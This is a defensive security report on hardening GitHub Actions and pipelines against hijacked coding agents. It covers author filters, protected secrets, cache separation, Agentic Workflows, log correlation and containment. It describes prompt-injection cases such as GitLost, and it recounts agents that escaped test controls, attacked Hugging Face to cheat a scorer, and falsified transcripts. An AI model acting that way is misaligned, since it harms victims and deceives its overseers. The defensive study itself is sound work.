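The author filter runs the agent only on pull requests from people on a trusted list. All nine attacks came from people outside that list, so the filter stopped every one, even with no other defence. However, the agent is still as easy to fool when it does run, and outside contributors lose their automatic review.

The filter would not help if someone had already merged a malicious instruction file, or if an attacker had taken over a trusted person's account. It might also let through a pull request from the company's own coding agent, even if that agent was following text planted in Slack. The tests did not include GitInject's two issue-based attacks because none of these defences applied to them.

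None of the nine attacks succeeded, but by the statistical method the researchers use elsewhere, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 30%. That limit assumes the attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, which they weren't, so the true rate could be higher. The cost figures are just as uncertain because they rest on five tasks.

The number of successful attacks can also be a poor measure of harm. When the researchers limited an agent to giving advice, all nine attacks still achieved their original aims. But the agent could no longer merge a malicious change by itself, which would matter a lot at Fernhill.

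A company can also require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider triggers. Refusing approval stops any attack that depends on that run, but once the maintainer approves it, the agent is as exposed as before.

### Settings for the rest of the chain

GitInject tested the job in which an agent reads a pull request. An attacker who gets past that job may still need to change a workflow, obtain a secret or publish a package, and other settings can block those steps.

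| Setting | Crossing it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Required review, with named owners for workflow files | From a proposed change to the pipeline's own instructions | Changes wait for a few people |
| Secrets released only to protected environments | From an ordinary job to a powerful credential | Some releases wait for approval |
| Read-only default token | From a hijacked job to the repository | Each workflow must list the extra access it needs |
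| Actions pinned to a full commit hash | From another project's altered code to the pipeline | Someone must review updates |
| Separate caches for untrusted and release jobs | From an outsider's job to a release | Slower builds |
| Limits on outbound traffic | From the runner to an attacker's server | A list of permitted destinations to maintain |
| Publishing with a short-lived identity | From a stolen publishing token to the package registry | Setting up each package |
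| Build provenance | From a package built elsewhere to users who check its origin | Users have to make the check |
| A delay before adopting new versions | From an altered release to the people who install it | Fixes arrive later |

### Controlling workflow files and who runs them

A repository can name code owners for particular files and require one of them to approve any change to those files. daily.dev's *GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning is eating open source* recommends doing this for the folder that contains the workflow files. An agent could then correct a page by itself but would need an owner's approval to change how the pipeline works.

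Code owner review before a merge can come too late to stop a harmful workflow from running. An agent with write access could add the workflow to a branch inside the repository, and a pull request from that branch may run it with the usual secrets before a code owner has read it, unless another rule holds the job back.

A workflow may also be able to give the required approval itself. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports that in 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left approval by workflows enabled by default so that existing automation would keep working. An administrator who requires one approval should check that it has to come from a person.

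GitHub has also begun to separate permission to change code from permission to run workflows (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*). Administrators can set rules for which people and apps may start a workflow and which events may trigger one. A company could then let an agent push code to a branch without letting it start a release.

In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) described a trial mode for these rules that would show administrators which runs a rule would have blocked before they enforced it. This would help because a strict rule can easily break forgotten automation. GitHub also planned to block the risky `pull_request_target` trigger by default from 2 November 2026, but a later notice gives the date as 2 December.

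### Limiting what a job can use

A GitHub environment is a named set of secrets with rules about which jobs may use them. For example, it can be set to release a publishing token only to jobs from the main branch, or only after a particular person approves. A workflow that ran from an agent's unreviewed branch would then not get the token.

These rules check where a job comes from, but not everything it loads. Cline's nightly release job would have met any rule about its branch and could still have loaded altered files from the cache. Someone approving the release would probably not have looked at those files either.

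GitHub's roadmap also included secrets tied to a particular workflow, so that an altered workflow would not receive them. Write access to a repository would no longer automatically include permission to manage its secrets.

A read-only default token limits what a hijacked job can do to the repository. Houwing notes that GitHub made read-only the default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of older ones had to make the switch themselves, so a repository that nobody has touched in years may still give every job write access.

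Read-only access doesn't fully contain a job. In 2024, Khan showed that a job with a read-only token and no secrets could still alter the build cache and use it to attack a release.

### Pinning code from other projects

Pinning an action to a full commit hash keeps a pipeline running the same code even if someone later moves the version tag. It would have protected pipelines from the tags that an attacker moved in the Trivy breach, as long as nobody updated the pin to the malicious version. The potential benefit is large, since researchers estimated that the wider campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials (reported in Trent, 2026, *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*).

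A pinned action can still use another action by its tag, so a company might pin everything in its own workflow files and still run code that changes without warning. GitHub released lockfiles in October 2026 to fix this. According to GitHub (2026), a lockfile records the exact commit for each action and for the actions it depends on. Administrators can require lockfiles, and when Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, proposes a new version of an action, it updates the lockfile in the same pull request.

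A hash can also mislead a reviewer. Houwing describes "impostor commits", which an attacker pushes to their own fork but a workflow can reference as if they belonged to the original project. A pull request could present such a commit as a routine update. Lockfiles don't solve this on their own, because GitHub still leaves users to decide whether a dependency is safe before locking it.

Houwing's *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action (2026)* recommends that maintainers of actions review their workflows, lock their dependencies and make their releases immutable, so that contents and tags can't change after publication. If Trivy's releases had been immutable, the attacker could not have moved their tags, even with the stolen token, but might still have published a new malicious version.

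### Separate caches

In 2024, an attacker used a build cache to compromise releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. A pull request from outside the project made a workflow run the attacker's code, which altered the cache. The release job then loaded the altered files and built two releases containing a program that mined cryptocurrency. The attacker published two more with a token that nobody had revoked. Giving the release job a separate cache would have prevented only the first two.

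GitHub blocked much of this path in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that runs in the default branch's context now gets read-only access to that branch's cache if someone without write access to the repository could have triggered it. Opening an issue is one such trigger, so the change would probably have blocked the cache step in Khan's attack on Cline. Some workflows now run more slowly because they can't write to the cache, unless their maintainers add a separate, trusted job to fill it.

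Jobs that start after a push to the main branch can still write to the shared cache, because only people and apps with write access can push. This protects a project from strangers, but if its own agent is hijacked and merges a harmful change, the next job is trusted and may save altered files for a later release. In September, GitHub added a `cache-mode` setting that lets maintainers restrict cache access further (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*). The most cautious choice is to build releases from scratch, without a cache.

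Outsiders can still read some cached files. Sultan (2026) warns in *What a GitHub Actions Cache Can Expose* that a pull request from a fork can reveal credentials that an earlier job left in the cache. Making the cache read-only doesn't prevent this, so jobs should not save credentials there.

### Limits on outbound traffic

In March 2026, GitHub-hosted runners could connect to any address on the internet, so malicious code could send a secret to an attacker's server. GitHub's roadmap described a firewall outside the runner, which would keep working even if an attacker took complete control of the machine. Companies would first monitor their normal traffic, then block everything else.

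InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that an early version of the firewall was recording outbound traffic by the summer. The logs help investigators, but a stolen secret has already been sent out by the time anyone reads them.

Even a strict firewall has to let a job reach GitHub. In GitInject, the workflow's sandbox blocked connections to outside servers, but agents still published credentials in GitHub comments. A workflow whose firewall allows comments also needs a control over what the agent writes in them.

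### Publishing packages

The npm registry offers trusted publishing, in which the pipeline authenticates itself for each release instead of storing a publishing token. This leaves no long-lived token for an attacker to steal or for a company to forget to revoke. If Cline had used only this method, the attacker could not have published version 2.3.0 with a token stolen weeks earlier.

An attacker who controls the approved workflow can still publish through it. npm's staged publishing holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, so the attacker must also deceive the maintainer or take over their account.

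Build provenance is a signed record of where a package came from and how it was built. It can expose a release that someone made elsewhere with a stolen token, because the record will be missing or wrong. But it can't show that the build was safe. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes a case in which the record was accurate but the build had used files from a poisoned cache.

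A similar dispute about signatures followed GitHub's security changes in 2026. InfoQ reports that some programmers wanted authors to sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions have long done. One critic described buying the expired domain of a package author's email address for eight dollars and taking control of the address, which would have let them send code to about 70,000 companies. Another programmer replied that Linux distributions are safer because fewer people can publish updates and releases are delayed, and that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too.

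This reply is convincing for attacks through the pipeline, where the attacker can often reach the signing key. Keeping the key on a separate device would help against a stolen account, but the author would still have to notice that the build was malicious before signing it.

### Waiting before installing

Dependabot now waits three days before proposing a routine update, which gives other people time to find a malicious release. That would have been long enough to avoid both the altered version of Cline and the malicious Trivy release of 19 March, because their makers dealt with them within hours.

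One critic quoted by InfoQ called waiting a very low-tech answer from a company that owns npm and has plenty of tools for analysing code. Another programmer pointed out that a delay works without anyone updating detection rules, and gives scanners time to work. But a delay doesn't help if nobody finds the problem before it ends, and a company that applies it to every release will also get urgent fixes late.

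Delays have to cover agents as well as people. A coding agent that installs packages while it works may never go through Dependabot. GitHub's package firewall, in public preview for Enterprise Cloud customers since October, can impose a waiting period on agents and runners. According to GitHub (2026), it can also check for known malware and for releases with weaker provenance than earlier ones. But someone has to configure each agent or runner to use it, and any they miss can still download a new package directly.

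InfoQ notes that GitHub's automatic changes are moderate, while the strongest protections, trusted publishing and staged publishing, remain optional. Maintainers with little attention to spare are probably the least likely to turn them on.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has combined several of these ideas in Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and would misuse the channels it was allowed to use. The agent can be Copilot, Codex or Claude Code. By default, according to GitHub, a task goes through these steps:

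1. An event, a schedule or a person starts the workflow.
2. Software filters what the agent may read.
3. The agent works in an isolated sandbox with no secrets, read-only GitHub tools and a short list of permitted network addresses. It saves any changes it wants to make as proposals.
4. Another job checks the proposals. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says it looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
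5. A separate job with limited permissions carries out the kinds of change that the workflow's owner allowed in advance.

The filter in the second step selects text by who wrote it and whether anyone has vetted it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* argues that filtering by content alone eventually fails, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions. But a strict setting for filtering by author also hides bug reports from strangers, as GitInject's author filter did.

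This design should stop an agent from publishing a stored credential, since the agent has none, and from pushing code directly. It offers less protection against harmful output of a kind the owner has allowed, such as a misleading code review posted as a comment.

*GitInject* gives no success rates for Agentic Workflows because Isbarov and colleagues did not test it. But in July 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed a serious weakness in it, which they named GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a stranger could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get the agent to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories.

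The agent needed neither a secret nor write access to the repository. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, the workflow could read text from the public, read the organisation's other repositories and post a public comment. Together these gave it all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Having a separate job post the comment didn't solve the problem, because the workflow allowed public comments. A "details" field in the form that Fernhill's reader agent fills in would have the same weakness.

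The clearest remedy, as for Invariant Labs' similar attack through GitHub's MCP server, is to deny an agent that reads public issues access to private repositories. In both cases, this makes bugs harder to investigate. GitHub's documentation treats the scope of the agent's token as one of the security boundaries, so the person who sets up the workflow has to set that scope correctly.

GitLost was a demonstration, and *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed attacks on real victims as of September. Separating proposals from actions still controls what an agent can change, but it can't keep private information out of a public comment if the agent is allowed to read that information and write the comment.

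### Removing Fernhill's weakest route

Both of Fernhill's pipelines can use the company's publishing token, although only the product pipeline needs it. An administrator could move the token into a protected environment in the product repository. If Fernhill's registry offers trusted publishing, a better option is to use that and accept releases only from the product's release workflow. Either way, someone must revoke the old token and confirm that it no longer works, which is the step that went wrong at Cline.

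On Fernhill's map, this removes the arrow from the documentation pipeline to the publishing token. The agent can still merge documentation corrections, and the pipeline can still publish the website. The table shows the chance that an attacker publishes a malicious package, again assuming that everything apart from review goes the attacker's way. It uses the earlier invented figures, in which review stops 20% of bad documentation changes and 90% of bad product changes.

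| Change at Fernhill | One attempt through the documentation | One attempt through the product | One attempt through each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Product review stops 99% of bad changes | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Documentation review stops 90% of bad changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| The documentation pipeline loses the publishing token | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that the two attempts are independent. Removing the token works better than either improvement in review and probably takes less work, because moving it is mostly a one-time job, while better documentation review would take someone's time with every change.

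The zero applies only to publishing the package through the documentation pipeline. A hijacked agent could still add a harmful download link to the documentation, and some customers might follow it. The administrator should check that the documentation pipeline has no other credential that can change the product repository or start its release.

A stranger can still use the product route by getting the agent to propose a malicious change, which the product pipeline will publish if a reviewer misses it. Staged publishing would require a second approval before customers received the new version. If the second person independently caught half of what the reviewer missed, the attacker's chance with one attempt would fall from 10% to 5%. The chance would hardly fall if that person only checked the version number before approving.

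## How can defenders detect movement made of permitted actions, and shut it off?

A hijacked agent can still use Fernhill's product route, and the company allows every action on it. To catch an attack there, defenders have to notice that several ordinary actions are harmful in combination, and the evidence is usually spread across at least three logs.

### What each log records

| Log | What it records | What it leaves out |
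|---|---|---|
| Slack's audit log | Logins, app installations, changes to an app's scopes and file downloads, with the account and network address | The text of messages |
| GitHub's audit log | Changes to members, apps, permissions and repository settings, and on some plans Git activity such as pushes | What an agent had read before it acted |
| A pipeline's log | The commit a job ran, its steps and their output | Who influenced the commit before it reached GitHub |

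In the export-bug example, a colleague without write access used a Slack thread to get the login check removed. Each of the three logs looks normal on its own, but someone who read them alongside the thread could see that a request from a person who can't change the code became a code change a few minutes later.

To join the logs, the company needs a list that matches up identities, because one person often has different account names in Slack and GitHub, and a pipeline job runs under an identity of its own. The company also needs to copy the logs somewhere central before they expire. GitHub keeps records of Git activity for only days, but an investigation may start months after the intrusion, as it did at Salesloft.

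### What an agent's own log has to add

Slack and GitHub can each record what an agent did there, but the agent's own software is best placed to connect what the agent read with what it did next. Its log needs to include four things that the other logs omit or record separately.

| Entry | Example at Fernhill |
|---|---|
| Source of the input | A public issue, written by an account without write access |
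| Tool called | "Open pull request" in the product repository, with the full details of the call |
| Approval given | A named maintainer approved the pipeline run for one particular commit |
| Resulting change elsewhere | The commit, the pull request and the pipeline job it started |

With these entries, an investigator can trace a bad release back to the issue that caused it. They can also find every session that read a planted issue, which matters because the same text may have reached several agents.

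Such a log will contain private conversations and probably some credentials that people pasted into them, so it needs protecting too. A company could store only a link to each message, but an attacker can delete the message afterwards. In the Cline case, the investigator had to recover a deleted issue from public archives. Keeping a copy with restricted access and deleting it after a few months seems a reasonable compromise.

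The agent must not be able to edit this log. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents that took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face or communicated with agents that did. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

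In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both findings can be true if the monitors used a separate record, as companies should want. Defenders can also compare the agent's log with GitHub's, which should list the same merges by that agent.

### Two attacks in 200,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and two of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises about two real alerts and 200 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 33 hours of work a day.

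The detector is accurate, but harmless actions outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. Joined logs let the company narrow the search before the detector runs. Suppose it examines only sequences in which untrusted input comes before a privileged change, such as a public issue followed by an edit to a workflow file. These number 400 a day, including both attacks. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the 398 harmless sequences, or about 0.4 a day. It also raises an average of 1.98 correct alerts a day, so 83% of its alerts are real (1.98 ÷ (1.98 + 0.4)).

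To get the same result from all 200,000 actions, the company would need a detector that raises about one false alarm per 500,000 harmless actions, a rate 500 times lower.

| What the detector examines | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 actions | 1.98 | 200 | 1% |
| 400 sequences, including both attacks | 1.98 | 0.4 | 83% |
| 400 sequences, including one attack | 0.99 | 0.4 | 71% |
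| 400 sequences, including both attacks, with a 5% false-alarm rate | 1.98 | 20 | 9% |

The last two rows relax assumptions that favour the narrower search. If the company's rule for choosing sequences leaves out one attack, the detector will miss it, though most alerts will still be real. The detector may well make more mistakes on the harmless sequences the rule selects, because they look more like attacks than ordinary actions do. Even if it wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise a tenth as many false alerts as before.

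Some attacks would never be in the 400. A thief who copies a token doesn't need untrusted input, and a request from a developer's stolen Slack account appears to come from a trusted person, so the company also needs to watch for tokens being used from new addresses and for unusual logins.

Datadog similarly narrows the search within GitHub. Its screening tool selects security-relevant events, such as pull requests and pushes, then passes the changes to a language model that classifies them in two stages. A company would need information from another source to tell whether a stranger's Slack message had prompted one of those pull requests.

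The share of alerts that are real also affects how much the company can automate. A system that stopped the agent at every alert would interrupt harmless work 200 times a day if 1% of alerts were real, but about twice in a five-day week if 83% were.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents moving through a company with valid credentials. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. Agents in the test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then attacked Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

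The agents entered through the system that processes datasets users upload, not through a workplace connector or text planted for one of Hugging Face's own agents. The case is relevant here because, once inside, they collected credentials for the company's chat and code systems and used one to start a build pipeline.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens a malicious dataset and returns some of its own settings |
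| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a production server |
| 11 July, 19:32 | Agents find a private key for the company's code repositories |
| 11 July, 21:06 | Agents confirm that a stolen token for the company's messaging platform works |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents join the company's private network and list its code repositories |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |

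Most of these times come from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, contains 17,613 actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's longer report, 4,914 of them date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got in. The agents took another 7,677 on 11 July.

A stolen credential also let the agents use a GitHub App with permission to change code and open pull requests. Dark Perimeter, a security podcast, adds that the app's token could write to issues and read information about pipeline runs. These permissions are normal for a programming tool, and many coding agents have similar ones.

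The agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which started the pipeline. The job then sent a signal over the network, presumably to show that the agents could run code there. OpenAI dates this to 13 July, while Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 23:08 on 12 July. Nobody merged the pull request or released anything from it, but the code still ran before anyone had to approve a merge, as it did at Trivy.

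According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, unless the review describes what remained after the pull request's branch was gone. An investigator who looks only at existing branches could miss an attack like this, so they should also check the audit log for branches that someone created and deleted.

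### Signals that nobody connected in time

The agents had some access to Hugging Face's systems for nearly 58 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to a language model that sorts security alerts and to the correlation of several signals. But according to noze's summary of the later report, several security tools had raised signals that nobody gave a high enough priority or put together while the attack was developing.

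Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked only late in the attack. The attack also ran from Saturday to Monday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Elastic, which sells detection software, has matched each stage of the attack to rules its products already had. This is decent evidence that the individual steps were detectable, but weaker evidence that a customer would have stopped them, since a correct alert may come among a hundred false ones.

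The agents' traffic was also hard to pick out. They ran no servers of their own and passed instructions through ordinary public websites, which a site reputation check would have allowed. They encoded what they sent, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents that were using Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the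 flaw they had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after it ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked the company to revoke them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. Until then, OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved but not that they had attacked Hugging Face, which had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know whose model was behind it.

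OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to stop the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made that judgment knowing what to look for. A business that rents an agent from someone else may not be able to see the agent's full reasoning.

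Hugging Face was delayed again when commercial AI models refused to analyse its logs of the attack because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Defenders who plan to use a model this way should test it on realistic attack logs before they need it.

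### The order of containment

Once a company believes that an attacker is using its agent, the order in which it responds matters:

1. Stop the agent. End its running sessions and pipeline jobs, and turn off the mentions, schedules and new issues that would start more.
2. Revoke the app's whole authorisation in every service it connects to.
3. Replace every secret that the agent or its runners could read.
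4. Check releases, branches and workflow files before reconnecting anything.

A copied token still works after the agent is stopped, so defenders have to revoke it quickly. They should issue new secrets only after that, because an attacker who still has access can steal those too, as may have happened at Trivy. If the evidence points to a stolen token from the start, defenders should revoke it before stopping the agent.

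Delay in the first step can give agents time to do more damage. When the alert that finally exposed the incident reached OpenAI at 12:03 on 19 July, the company had no quick way to halt every affected test, and responders began stopping them at 17:37. In the meantime, agents stole pipeline tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute, by comparison, stopped all its runs within an hour of its own alert that month. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by agent, task or type of work. A company with agents in Slack and GitHub needs a similar tool, and someone on duty at weekends who is authorised to use it without asking first.

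Revoking a single token is often not enough. A GitHub user who authorises one app can have many tokens for it, one for each computer and each new login, and revoking one leaves the rest working. An attacker with a GitHub App's private key can keep making new tokens until the company replaces the key. Agents did much the same at OpenAI on 19 July, when they found signing material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to make themselves a new administrator token.

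Revoking the whole authorisation also disconnects everyone who uses the app legitimately. Fernhill might lose a day's work as a result, which is a good reason to rehearse the revocation.

The list of secrets to replace should include everything the attacker could have read, even if the logs don't show that they read it. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets stolen at Hugging Face, and a better search might still miss some. According to GitHub, an ordinary runner keeps agents' tokens and connectors' keys in settings and files that every program on the machine can see. A hijacked agent may also find login keys there and more secrets in old workflow logs. After the secrets are replaced, someone should check that each old credential has stopped working, which is the step that failed at Cline.

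Hugging Face compared the digital fingerprints of its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) with the ones it expected, and they matched. A company can do this only if it keeps the expected fingerprints where an attacker can't change them.

### The Miasma worm and a token from January

*Miasma worm, Part 2* (Florescu, 2026) shows how easily a careful person can miss one of these steps. Florescu, who maintains several open-source packages, rebuilt two computers from scratch in mid-May. On 3 June, somebody put malicious code in Florescu's repositories using a GitHub token that one of the old installations had created on 17 January. Wiping the computer had deleted the local copy of the token, but GitHub still accepted it.

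The token belonged to GitHub's command-line tool, not an AI agent, though the worm's code was designed to run when someone opened a repository with an AI coding tool. According to GitHub's logs, the requests came from an address in Microsoft's cloud. Two-factor authentication made no difference because the attacker already had a token. Florescu suspects an infected software package stole the token but can't prove it.

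At first, Florescu found one malicious commit in each of five repositories, all apparently made by GitHub's automation account. A fuller search found a second in each repository, on a less-used branch. These second commits carried Florescu's name, dull descriptions such as "Update deps", and false dates, one in November 2023. The same code had also reached a repository in a separate organisation that Florescu controls, within the same 49 seconds.

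Whoever creates a commit this way can choose the author's name and the date, so neither is good evidence. GitHub's record of when a request arrived, and with which token, is much harder to fake. Florescu recommends searching every branch for the malicious file, using a copy of the repository that doesn't unpack its files, so that no editor or agent can run them. If a company uses coding agents, the search should cover both the workflow files and the instruction and settings files that agents load automatically.

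After saving a copy of the commits as evidence, Florescu then removed them from each branch's history, because reverting them would have left the malware available to download. GitHub also had to purge the commits, since a deleted commit can remain reachable through other people's forks. The npm packages that people install were never affected.

The clean-up took an afternoon but started four days late, because GitHub's automated systems had detected the strange activity and suspended Florescu's account on 4 June. The suspension left the malicious code online and locked out the person who most wanted to remove it. A company can avoid this delay by giving a second administrator, with a separate account, the power to take down its repositories.
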